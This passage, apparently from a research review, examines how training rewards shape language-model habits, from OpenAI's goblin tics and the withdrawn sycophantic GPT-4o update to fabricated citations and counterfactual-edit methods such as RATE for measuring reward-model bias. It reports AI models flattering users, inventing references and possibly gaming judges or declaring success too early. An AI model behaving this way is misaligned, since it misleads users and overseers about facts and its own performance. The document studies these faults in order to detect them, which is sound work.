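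However, the judging instructions without the rubric listed conciseness among five qualities to score and told the judges to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. The size of the preference for the starting policy therefore depends partly on these instructions. The same trained policy improved on HealthBench, whose rubrics also mostly reward the presence of content. The two evaluations give opposite results on whether training helped, and the study has no human comparison of the full answers that could settle the question.

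Mahmoud and colleagues found that pooling data across prompts can hide the effect of training. Across all prompts and checkpoints, responses that met more rubric criteria did not contain more false claims, because hard prompts produced both low rubric scores and many errors. When they compared each prompt only with itself across checkpoints, higher rubric scores went with more false claims. The same problem arises when researchers pool prompts to estimate a feature's covariance with the reward.

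The panel's three judgments per criterion take a lot of compute, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that takes less. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses, and calculated how much less probable the policy made those responses without the rubric. If training teaches the policy to write responses that satisfy the rubric, this difference shrinks towards zero. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, although the training reward kept rising to the end. The method shows when to stop training, but not which feature caused the problem. It also needs a written rubric, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have.

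### Drift under rewards that check only correctness

Some changes appear even when the reward favors no particular style. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the odd and sometimes unreadable language that reasoning models use while working towards an answer. Their reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, however the reasoning was worded. They prove that this reward puts no limit on how far the wording can move from human language. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, does set a limit.

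Researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using both reinforcement learning and supervised training, with five seeds each. To measure how readable each model's reasoning was, they cut it off at ten points and asked three other models to guess the final answer from the fragment, without showing them the question. When the reasoning is easier to follow, the other models can guess the answer from a shorter fragment.

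For the Llama and Gemma models, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. The supervised versions of these two models were also more accurate (32% against 23% for Llama), so Sullivan and Koller repeated the comparison with supervised checkpoints of similar accuracy, and the difference remained. For Qwen, the difference was close to zero. They attribute this to Qwen's head start, since about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer, which required no new way of reasoning.

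Reinforcement learning changed models differently depending on the seed. After it, Llama and Gemma models trained with one seed had more trouble following the reasoning of models trained with another seed than their supervised counterparts did. This suggests comparing seeds to test whether a reward favours a feature. A feature the reward consistently favours should become more common in most seeds, whereas a side effect of training may increase in one run and not in the next.

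The study is a limited control because it compares reinforcement learning with supervised training rather than with the untrained model, so part of the difference may come from supervised training making the reasoning clearer. It also used only one dataset and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Still, the policy's outputs contained strange wording even though the study used no reward model, so such wording is not enough to show that a reward model is at fault.

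### When longer outputs are an improvement

Training can also change behaviour because the new behaviour works better. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from the OpenThoughts-Agent project, which trains language models to do computer tasks by issuing commands, known as tool calls. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems, rewarding it for passing automatic tests, and compared its behaviour on 100 held-out software tasks before and after training.

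| Average per attempt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of explicit thinking | 30.3 | 65.4 |
| Phrases of self-correction | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 |
| Failed tool calls | 5.9 | 8.8 |

An LLM judge, GPT-5, read 30 pairs of attempts at the same task and preferred the later one in 25. Raoof and colleagues concluded that the policy had learned to explore more and was not exploiting the reward. They point out that a policy gaming a fragile parser would not make more failed calls, and that the failure rate per call rose only from 31.6% to 35.8%. They also argue that the policy had not learned to stop early to collect a reward, because the share of calls that declare the task finished rose from 1.9% to 3.0%. That argument is weak, because a policy that declared success too soon would also make more such calls. The test results are more convincing, because 18 of the 100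 tasks went from failure to success and only one went the other way.

The favourable verdict applies only to a checkpoint that the researchers kept from before the model's performance collapsed. Later in training, the model spent more and more tokens on thinking and made fewer tool calls, about 80% of attempts ran out of time, and the average reward fell from about 0.51 to 0.13. The collapse was not overoptimization, because the training reward itself fell.

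A second run used the same starting model and training method, but trained on freelance-style tasks that a language model had checked. Thinking tokens fell by 42%, self-correction by 59% and tool calls by 8%, while the reward rose steadily and GPT-5 again preferred the later attempts (22 of 30). The two runs changed in opposite directions, which suggests that the training tasks, rather than reinforcement learning itself, determine whether a policy becomes more or less wordy. But the two comparisons appear to use different test tasks, since the same starting model averaged 0.63 self-corrections in one and 19.7 in the other. The different test tasks could explain some of the contrast.

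*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a study from the company FuturixAI, includes control runs that are normally missing. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with four rewards and kept everything else the same. One reward was the answer key and one was a coin flip. The other two came from LLM judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, which estimated the probability that an answer was correct. One judge read this probability from the model's ordinary output, and the other used an extra component trained to make decisions. The researchers calibrated both judges on about 1,000 labelled answers, so that answers scored 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time.

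| Reward | Accuracy on held-out problems | Mean response length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% | 837 tokens |
| Coin flip | 72.8% | 863 tokens |
| Judge with ordinary output | 75.5% | 856 tokens |
| Judge with decision component | 76.8% | 1,056 tokens |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 tokens |

Training with the decision component made responses 26% longer, and training with the answer key, which cannot favour length, produced the same growth. Without the answer-key result, the growth might look like the length bias familiar from 2023. Longer reasoning presumably helped the model reach correct answers, although training with the judge with ordinary output achieved most of the improvement without it.

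Agnihotri and Kapoor also report that length grew without any rise in reward. Since accuracy climbed during training, this probably means that reward rose no more than accuracy justified. Average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout the run, whereas a policy exploiting the judge would have pushed it above that share. They used one seed per reward, and their company built the decision model, so an independent replication would be valuable.

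### Which comparison runs a drift curve needs

A drift curve on its own shows whether a feature became more or less common in one run, by how much, and when in training. It doesn't show whether the reward caused the change or whether the change is bad, and each of those questions needs its own comparison. A flat curve doesn't rule out a shortcut in the reward model, as the example of hedging phrases showed.

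| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Same training with a random reward | Does the feature change even when the reward carries no information? |
| Same training with an answer key or a stronger judge | Does a better reward also make the feature more common? |
| Several seeds | Does the change repeat from run to run? |
| A reward for the feature alone | How much of the measured improvement could the feature produce by itself? |
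| A stronger reference for the same responses | Does quality rise along with the training reward? |

Suppose the share of gardening answers with a closing offer rises from 12% to 45% after a policy trains on a reward model. Training on a random reward instead raises it to 14%, and training on a stronger judge raises it to 20%. If these effects add up, which is only an approximation, 2 points of the 33-point rise come from training itself, 6 more also appear under the stronger judge, and the remaining 25 are specific to the reward model. If that 25-point gap recurs across several seeds, the reward model is very probably responsible, though it may be rewarding something that accompanies the offer, such as a friendly tone.

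Gardening advice has no answer key, so the stronger judge has to serve as the reference, and it can share the weaker judge's faults. The policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge still wrote answers 1.6 to 2.8 times as long as before, because both judges applied rubrics that mostly rewarded added content. Comparing the two judges cannot reveal a fault in the rubrics.

Few studies make all these comparisons, mainly because they take so much compute. Each main run by Mahmoud and colleagues took about a day and a half on 16 GPUs, and they did not have the compute for several seeds. Sullivan and Koller ran five seeds but had no learned reward to test. Agnihotri and Kapoor had a random reward and an answer key but ran only one seed. Outsiders studying a released chatbot usually have none of these runs and must work from its outputs alone.

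## Evidence from released chatbots

Released chatbots also pick up odd habits, and their developers have the records needed to trace them, including the outputs sampled during training and their scores. OpenAI has published accounts of two such habits. Outside researchers can sometimes study open models whose intermediate versions are public.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the fuller of the two accounts. It describes a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins that began with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. After that launch, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.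 OpenAI didn't find the level alarming at the time.

The habit became hard to miss with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which users were seeing it. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message) asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference. But mentions had also been growing from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions.

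Staff then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

OpenAI applied this signal only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread to responses without the prompt, and that reusing model outputs for supervised fine-tuning could then reinforce it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

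### What the goblin evidence supports

Only one step in this account compares scores. The others are counts.

| Finding | Kind of evidence | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| "Goblin" up 175% after GPT-5.1 | Count in user traffic, before and after a launch | New users or topics, or any other change in the model |
| Two-thirds of mentions in the Nerdy personality | Count in user traffic, by setting | The prompt's request for playful language |
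| Higher scores for creature words in 76.2% of datasets | Comparison of outputs for the same task | Jokes, metaphors or anything else that accompanies the words |
| Similar growth with and without the Nerdy prompt | Counts over training, in two conditions | Another reward signal or data source that affects both conditions |
| Creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | Search of training data | Legitimate uses, since OpenAI gives no normal rate for comparison |

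Matching by task removes much of the ambiguity, since a request for a fantasy story can't create a difference just because such stories contain goblins. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a share of 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). If the words made no difference, 16 or more of 21 independent datasets would favour them only about 1.3% of the time. Picking one signal out of many would make a chance result more likely, but OpenAI already suspected personality training before it looked.

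The comparison estimates whether creature words and the reward are correlated among answers to the same task. A correlation is enough to explain why the words spread, but it does not show that they raised the score. A reward for a nerdy, playful manner should favour playful answers, and an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI nonetheless makes a causal claim when it writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". It could have tested this claim by replacing the goblin with an ordinary comparison and rescoring the answer, but it reports no such controlled edits.

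OpenAI also doesn't report the size of the score difference. With λ at 0.5, an advantage of 0.05 points would raise the odds of a goblin by about 10%, and an advantage of 0.5 points would multiply them by 2.7. Either size is compatible with a positive difference in 76.2% of datasets. The effect also depends on the weight of the Nerdy signal relative to the other rewards, which OpenAI doesn't give. It is unclear whether the signal came from a reward model trained on preferences or from an LLM judge.

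Later events don't settle the cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses, as expected once the prompt was gone. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it reported no results from a model trained after both changes. Even if goblins vanished from such a model, nobody could tell which change was responsible. GPT-5.5, which started training before OpenAI found the cause, used the words more than GPT-5.4 although it never had the Nerdy personality, so by then the habit clearly didn't depend on the prompt. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026), banned goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless the user's query clearly called for them.

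### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A year earlier, OpenAI had to withdraw an entire update to GPT-4o. The version it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th. Staff changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* initially attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) was more specific. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed the user ratings had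 probably made things worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

In a weighted sum, changing the weights could cause this even if neither signal changed. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, and user ratings score it 0.5 points above. The flattering answer's combined score is 0.06 points lower when the primary signal has 70% of the weight, but 0.02 points higher when it has 60%. Testing each signal separately wouldn't reveal this reversal, because it depends on the weights.

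OpenAI called this diagnosis an early assessment. It described no comparison of scores between flattering and frank answers, and no training run without the new signal. It seems to have inferred the most likely cause from the list of changes. Restoring the old version undid all the changes at once, so the return to more balanced answers doesn't show which one caused the sycophancy. OpenAI was more cautious about memory, which it had seen worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

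Offline evaluations before release looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal. A policy that had learned to please raters would do well in such a trial, so it was a poor check on the reward. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI later called that the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

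### Comparing versions of open models

Outsiders can count features before and after training only if a developer publishes both versions. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares two versions of a small Llama model released by Meta, a base model and an instruction-tuned model trained partly on preferences. Each version continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The tuned version used the adjective "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the base version. That ratio is very uncertain because the base version used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. However, almost all the words that the tuned version used much more than the base version did were also more common in its text than in the human authors' text.

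To test whether people prefer the favoured words, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 raters, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire raters in the Global South. The raters chose between two abstracts of similar length on the same subject, one with many of the words and one with few. They chose the abstract with many 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of only about 0.1.

Even this small preference is doubtful. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis, which allows for differences between raters and between pairs, has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The very small p-value reported for that analysis comes from testing the share against zero, not 50%. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", raters chose it 46.6% of the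 time. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that other features of style may have accompanied the words, and that their raters only stand in for the people whose feedback developers used.

### Fabricated citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied a more harmful behavior: language models often invent references. They may do this because they don't know the real ones, but training may also reward answers that look well sourced, and a fake reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check. Naboulsi publicly committed to the hypotheses, statistical models and exclusion rules before querying any language model.

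The 900 questions covered US federal case law, science and medicine. They were divided equally among well-known works, real but rarely cited works, and works that don't exist. A model is unlikely to have memorized a rarely cited work, but an honest answer about one could still contain a real citation. Naboulsi predicted that post-training (the further training applied to a base model) would increase fabrication most for questions about rarely cited works.

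The main analysis used twelve public checkpoints from three model families. Each family had four: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training, and the final model. Every checkpoint answered each question under four prompts. One was the plain question, one asked for at least two citations, one allowed the model to admit uncertainty, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Of the 43,200 answers, 59% contained citations. Naboulsi checked these against databases and, where that was inconclusive, used an LLM judge that could search the web.

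For rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose with post-training, from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. But the rise was not significantly steeper than for well-known works, so the registered prediction failed. The design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated difference was then slightly in the opposite direction.

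The clearest result came from changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed. Asking for citations raised fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained checkpoints and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes. Length alone doesn't explain this, because post-trained checkpoints fabricated 28 points more often when asked for citations than when asked for a long answer. The fall in the base models is less certain, because they mostly stopped citing anything and a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three additions, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

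The absolute rates depend on an imperfect judge. Naboulsi alone labelled a sample of 150 citations by hand. In that sample, the judge flagged 78% of the fabricated citations, and 22% of the citations it flagged were not fabricated.

These results fit the idea that a reward encouraged fake citations, but they also fit the simpler explanation that post-training teaches models to do as they are asked, including citing sources they don't have. Supervised fine-tuning had already raised the odds of fabrication to about ten times those of the base models, and the odds were seventeen times higher than the base models' after preference training and at the end of post-training. Most of the rise therefore came before any reward or preference comparison was used, although the fine-tuning examples may themselves have favoured answers with many sources.

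Naboulsi also built a stand-in for the missing reward, a simple preference model that uses only surface features of citations and doesn't check whether the cited works exist. It preferred the final version's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs from a model family it hadn't been trained on. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, so the preference depended almost entirely on citation count. This shows that a reward for citation count would favour the post-trained models, but it doesn't show that their developers used such a reward.

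Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be reward hacking but that this is unproven. Proving it would require changing the reward during training, for example by adding a check that cited works exist, and seeing whether fabrication falls. Outsiders with enough compute could run that experiment on an open model, but not on ChatGPT.

### What outsiders cannot observe

The goblin case shows that outsiders can detect a habit in a closed model without being able to find its cause. Before OpenAI explained the habit, the chatbot comparison site Arena had used its own traffic to plot the rise of "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" across GPT models, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Commenters guessed, among other things, that models trying too hard to write well become fixated on a few tricks. The post also describes about an hour of failed attempts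 to elicit "goblin" in simple one-message chats. Large-scale traffic showed that the habit was real, while a handful of prompts could easily have suggested that it wasn't. Neither method could have shown that the cause was a reward signal for one optional personality.

Outsiders may not know which model they are measuring. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the current models of eight developers in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*. They note that a model's name in an API, the interface through which programs use it, doesn't guarantee fixed weights. Xiaomi, for instance, replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a less repetitive version in September 2026 without changing the name. Someone counting a phrase before and after that date would see a change without knowing the cause. Consumer apps may not disclose the underlying model at all. Wu and colleagues conclude that public reports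 from users can't isolate what in a model's training produced a habit. They also recommend judging whether each use of a phrase is warranted, because a raw count doesn't distinguish a useful technical term from a tic.

Habits that are harder to count may go unnoticed. *The goblins are the paperclips* (2026), another LessWrong post, points out that a text search can find a single noun, but a shift in formatting or in how often a model uses its tools is much less conspicuous. The post also claims that rewards probably affect behavior in other contexts far more often than anyone notices. This is a guess, but developers could test it on their own training records.

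Developers can score two versions of an answer with the actual reward and, if the difference looks important, train again without the suspect signal. Outsiders can show the same two answers to raters or to a public reward model, but the result describes those raters or that model rather than the reward used in training. Developers don't always use their access, as the GPT-4o account shows. When they do, outsiders can't check the result from a summary such as 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI could make its goblin finding easier to assess without releasing the reward by publishing the number of datasets, the average score difference and the scores of a few hundred edited pairs.

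## Confirming a suspected feature with controlled edits

OpenAI's account of the goblins lacked controlled edits, which supply pairs of answers that differ in one feature only. What such edits estimate is the effect of the feature:

effect = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

Here X is a prompt, Y(1) is a response with the feature, Y(0) is the same response without it, and R is the reward model's score. The average is over prompts and pairs. Only one version of each response exists at the start, so someone has to write the other, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of that rewrite.

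Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, took this definition from causal inference. They point out that it combines two averages: how much responses with the feature lose when it is removed, and how much responses without it gain when it is added. These can differ a lot, since a closing offer may suit a long set of planting instructions and look odd after a one-line answer. Researchers should remove the feature from best-of-n winners to learn why those responses scored highly, and add it to ordinary responses to learn whether training will push a policy to add it.

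### What counting leaves open

Comparing the average scores of existing responses with and without the feature is easier than editing responses, but even with unlimited data, the difference in scores includes the effects of everything that accompanies the feature, as when headings got credit for lists in the earlier worked example. This error can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that a leading reward model from the Skywork family tended to score longer responses higher across RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Yet when they had correct mathematics solutions rewritten at greater length, the model scored the solution above a wrong answer 67.7% of the time, down from 75.2%. The correlation pools responses to different prompts, and the longer ones may also have been better.

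Edits measure what a feature adds to the score, but that doesn't settle whether a policy will use the feature more, as the earlier example of hedging phrases showed. Reber and colleagues also say it isn't clear how an effect on the reward carries over to a policy trained on that reward.

### Ways to make the pair

| Method | Example | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that strips markup | Remove bold text, headings and bullets | The answer becomes harder to scan, and list items may run together |
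| Rule that deletes a phrase | Cut the closing offer | The answer gets shorter and may end abruptly |
| Fixed insertion | Put "I'm not entirely sure" before the answer | The answer gets longer, always with the same words |
| Rewrite by a language model | "Make this longer and change nothing else" | Spelling, layout, tone and sometimes content |

Rule-based edits take little compute and work the same way every time, so a researcher can read the code and know exactly what changed. *DynaCF* uses them to find shortcuts while a reward model is still in training. Its rules strip markup, cut repeated sentences and filler, and replace confident, flattering or formulaic phrases with neutral ones. Mathematics and code need their own rules, because a small cut can make a correct answer wrong. The mathematics rules remove greetings and headings but leave equations alone, and the code rules mostly trim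 the explanation around the program. Rules can't make an answer more helpful or less flattering in substance, because that requires understanding the text.

For such features, researchers use a language model to rewrite the text, and the wording of the instruction defines the feature. "More helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" produce different rewrites. Reber and colleagues had to revise their instructions after reading the results, in which the model often answered a response phrased as a question instead of rewriting it. Some features also don't apply to some texts. One response was a neutral question about whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites for sentiment, the question was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

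If the suspected feature is an extra sentence, such as a closing offer of help, the version with it is longer whether the researcher inserted the sentence or removed it. Averaging the two estimates doesn't remove any effect of length. One remedy is a control edit that inserts a neutral sentence of the same length. The effect of the offer is then the difference in reward between the version with the offer and the version with the neutral sentence.

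### Why one rewrite misleads, and what a second one does

Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o for all their rewrites, and it corrects typos even when told to change nothing else. To test the consequences, they added typos only to film reviews that begin with a vowel, then estimated how much an opening vowel affects the score from FsfairX, the reward model that strongly favoured bold text in earlier tests. The true effect of an opening vowel should be about zero.

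One misspelled review began with "It" and scored −7.6. When told to start it with a consonant, GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the result also scored −5.6. The two rewrites have the same corrected spelling but different openings, and the difference between their scores is zero, as it should be.

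This is the whole idea of RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. Write Re(y, 1) for the rewriter's version of a response y with the feature and Re(y, 0) for its version without it. For a response that starts with the feature, the estimate is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)),

and for one that starts without it,

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Neither formula uses the original response's score. Averaging the first over all responses that originally have the feature gives its effect where it already occurs, and averaging the second over those that lack it gives the effect of adding it. The overall effect is the mean of these two averages, weighted by group size.

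Suppose a gardening answer with a closing offer scores 3.0. A rewriter removes the offer, and the score falls to 1.8. The rewriter then puts the offer back, and the new version scores 2.3. The single-rewrite estimate of the offer's effect is 3.0 − 1.8 = 1.2. But the original and the restored version both have the offer, so the 0.7 difference between them must come from other changes the rewriter made. Comparing the two rewrites gives a corrected estimate of 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.2 predicts that raters prefer the version with the offer 77% of the time, and a gap of 0.5 predicts 62%. A researcher who compared the larger figure with raters' actual preferences could wrongly conclude that the reward model overvalues the offer.

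The correction requires that the rewriter's side effects follow the same distribution whether it is adding the feature or removing it. The score must also be the sum of two parts, one that depends on the feature and on properties that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and one that depends only on the side effects. Side effects then contribute equally on average to the scores of both rewritten versions, so the subtraction cancels them and leaves only the effect of the feature.

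Either assumption can fail. If the rewriter adds a warm sentence whenever it restores an offer, and that sentence is worth 0.2, the true effect in the example is only 0.3. Side effects can also build up. If each rewrite adds polish worth p points, the restored version, which was rewritten twice, gains p points more than the version rewritten once. The estimate is then p too high for responses that started with the feature and p too low for the rest. In an evenly split dataset these errors cancel in the overall average, but each group's average is still wrong.

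If the score isn't a simple sum, RATE measures a feature's effect only in the kind of text the rewriter produces. Suppose an offer adds 0.5 points to a polished answer and 0.1 to a careless one. Both rewritten versions are polished, so RATE gives 0.5 even if the policy under study writes carelessly. More generally, edited text may be unlike anything a policy writes. Starting from the policy's own responses and checking the probability the policy assigns to the edited versions partly guards against this.

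### Tests of RATE and results on real reward models

As Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words in the vowel test, the estimates from a single rewrite and from comparing existing reviews became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they used a classifier that detects positive sentiment in place of the reward model and measured the effect of length on its output. They made positive reviews in the sample increasingly likely to be long, until all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The estimate from comparing existing reviews changed greatly as they did this. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but drifted downwards, and only the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

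These tests show that the method returns zero when the true effect is zero. A further test measured how helpfulness affects scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The true effect was unknown, but it should stay the same when the mix of data changes. Both kinds of rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant, while the estimate from comparing existing responses rose as helpful answers became more complex.

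The researchers then tested FsfairX, ArmoRM and NCSOFT's OffsetBias, a reward model designed to reduce several biases of FsfairX, including its supposed preference for length. Sorting existing responses by attribute gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The reduction in length bias from FsfairX to OffsetBias looked smaller under RATE, and the RATE results also suggested that OffsetBias may have started to penalize complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of careless measurement.

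For length, that conclusion is stronger than the method supports. One sample text is a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives, which ArmoRM scored 0.134. The lengthened version scored 0.174, and the version shortened again scored 0.163. The single-rewrite effect is 0.040 and the corrected one 0.010. Some of the difference between these estimates comes from GPT-4o tidying the capital letters and layout. But the shortened version still explains advantages that the original only lists. An instruction to shorten a text doesn't set a target length, so the second rewrite may undo only part of the first, and the corrected estimate then measures a smaller change in length. Dividing each effect by the number of words changed would make the two estimates comparable.

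The second rewrite adds little to the bill. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Edits that reverse a preference

A researcher can look for edits that change which of two responses scores higher, instead of averaging score differences. Jiang and colleagues did this in their work on contrastive explanations, which Pathmanathan and Huang describe. A language model rewrites responses along attributes the researcher lists in advance, and the rewrites that reverse the reward model's choice serve as explanations of that choice.

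Such an explanation is easy to read, but the number of reversals depends on both the size of the edit's effect and how close the original scores were. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 0.5 reverses the preference if the two scores were 0.3 apart, but not if they were 2 apart. The approach also can't discover a feature that is missing from the list. This is Pathmanathan and Huang's main objection, and they point out that a reward model's behaviour depends on its architecture and training method as well as on the preference data.

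*DynaCF* edits the preferred response in each training pair, measures how far its score gap to the rejected response moves, and adds a penalty if the edited response now loses. Pairs with high values then count for less in training. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model, this raised accuracy on the hardest comparisons in the RM-Bench benchmark from 41.3% to 50.0%. But the measure uses the absolute size of each movement. If removing lists raises half the scores by 0.3 and lowers the other half by 0.3, the average movement is 0.3 even though the average effect is zero. The measure can therefore identify unstable pairs but can't show that the reward model overvalues lists.

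### Checking the edits

*DynaCF* filters its edits with simple rules. An edited response must not be empty or identical to the original. It must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original in ordinary text, 75% in code and 85% in mathematics. Edits to code and mathematics must also keep every number. The procedure shortens a response only if it is substantially longer than the rejected one. If no edit passes, the training pair keeps its full weight, so a failed edit doesn't count as evidence of a shortcut.

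These rules catch severe damage but would miss the deletion of a single "not" from a 100-word answer, which reverses the meaning while leaving 99% of the words in place. The researchers accept that some edits may still alter useful information or fail to remove the cue completely.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) also checks meaning. It studies text classifiers, which assign labels instead of scoring responses, but the procedure would carry over to reward models. GPT-4o writes an edit that removes a feature. A short program confirms that the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from another developer, judges whether the correct label is unchanged. Rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with the reasons. Using two model families reduces the risk that the checker approves an edit because it resembles the checker's own writing. The program matters because language models can be unreliable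 at detecting features. Qwen3-32B agreed with a program 99.5% of the time on simple features but only 84.8% of the time on features that combine several conditions.

A human reviewer then audited 100 edits that had passed. The original label was still correct in 94, and the feature was gone in 98. Most of the label failures were subtle, such as "never" softened to "rarely". A reward model has no label to preserve, so the equivalent check is whether the edit left the quality and content of the response unchanged. That is harder to judge, so the success rate would probably be below 94%. If 6% of edits are bad and each lowers the reward by a point, the average shifts by 0.06, which is negligible beside an effect of 0.5 but not beside one of 0.1.

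Comparing the scores of the original and restored versions is another check, and it requires no human reader. If the rewrites changed only the feature, restoring it would restore the original scores. Reber and colleagues rewrote dialogues from hh-rlhf for sentiment, scored them with ArmoRM, and found that restoring the sentiment did not restore the scores. Counting other features, such as words, list items and typos, before and after the edit can show what else changed.

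The choice of rewriter can also affect the result. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of ten language models' writing, and compared this with scores from five reward models. The correlations were weak on average, around 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size for particular language models, some positive and some negative. A rewriter's style could therefore raise or lower scores. A double rewrite puts both versions in that style, which removes the problem if the score is a simple sum of the effects of separate features. Repeating the measurement with rewriters from several developers would test this, since an effect that appears with only one rewriter probably comes from that rewriter. This kind of style can't be edited alone, because changing it means changing most of the words, so the evidence that reward models respond to it is only correlational.

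Researchers who test many features also need to allow for chance. With 40 features that have no effect, a 5% significance test will flag two on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 · k/40. Suppose the five smallest are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.0035, 0.012 and 0.03, and all the others are above 0.05. The third is below its threshold of 0.00375, but the fourth and fifth are above theirs, so three features pass instead of the five that would pass an uncorrected test. Ravuru and Srivastava applied this procedure to the correlations between candidate features and labels, and kept only the features that passed again on a separate part of the data.

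A feature that fails such a test may still have an effect. In Ravuru and Srivastava's data on whether one sentence follows from another, the feature most strongly correlated with a label was a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second. Removing it lowered the probability of that label by 7.4 percentage points on average. With only 27 edited pairs, the result was not significant for either of two classifiers, and they classed the feature as unused. Two features with slightly smaller average effects passed the test for one of the classifiers, with 75 and 78 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculated that the test on 27 pairs had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. An 80% chance would have required about 80 pairs.

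### Length, hedging and agreement in leading reward models

Fein and colleagues used paired texts to test five reward models for biases that developers have known about for years. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and one is an older model built on DeBERTa. One of the five led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

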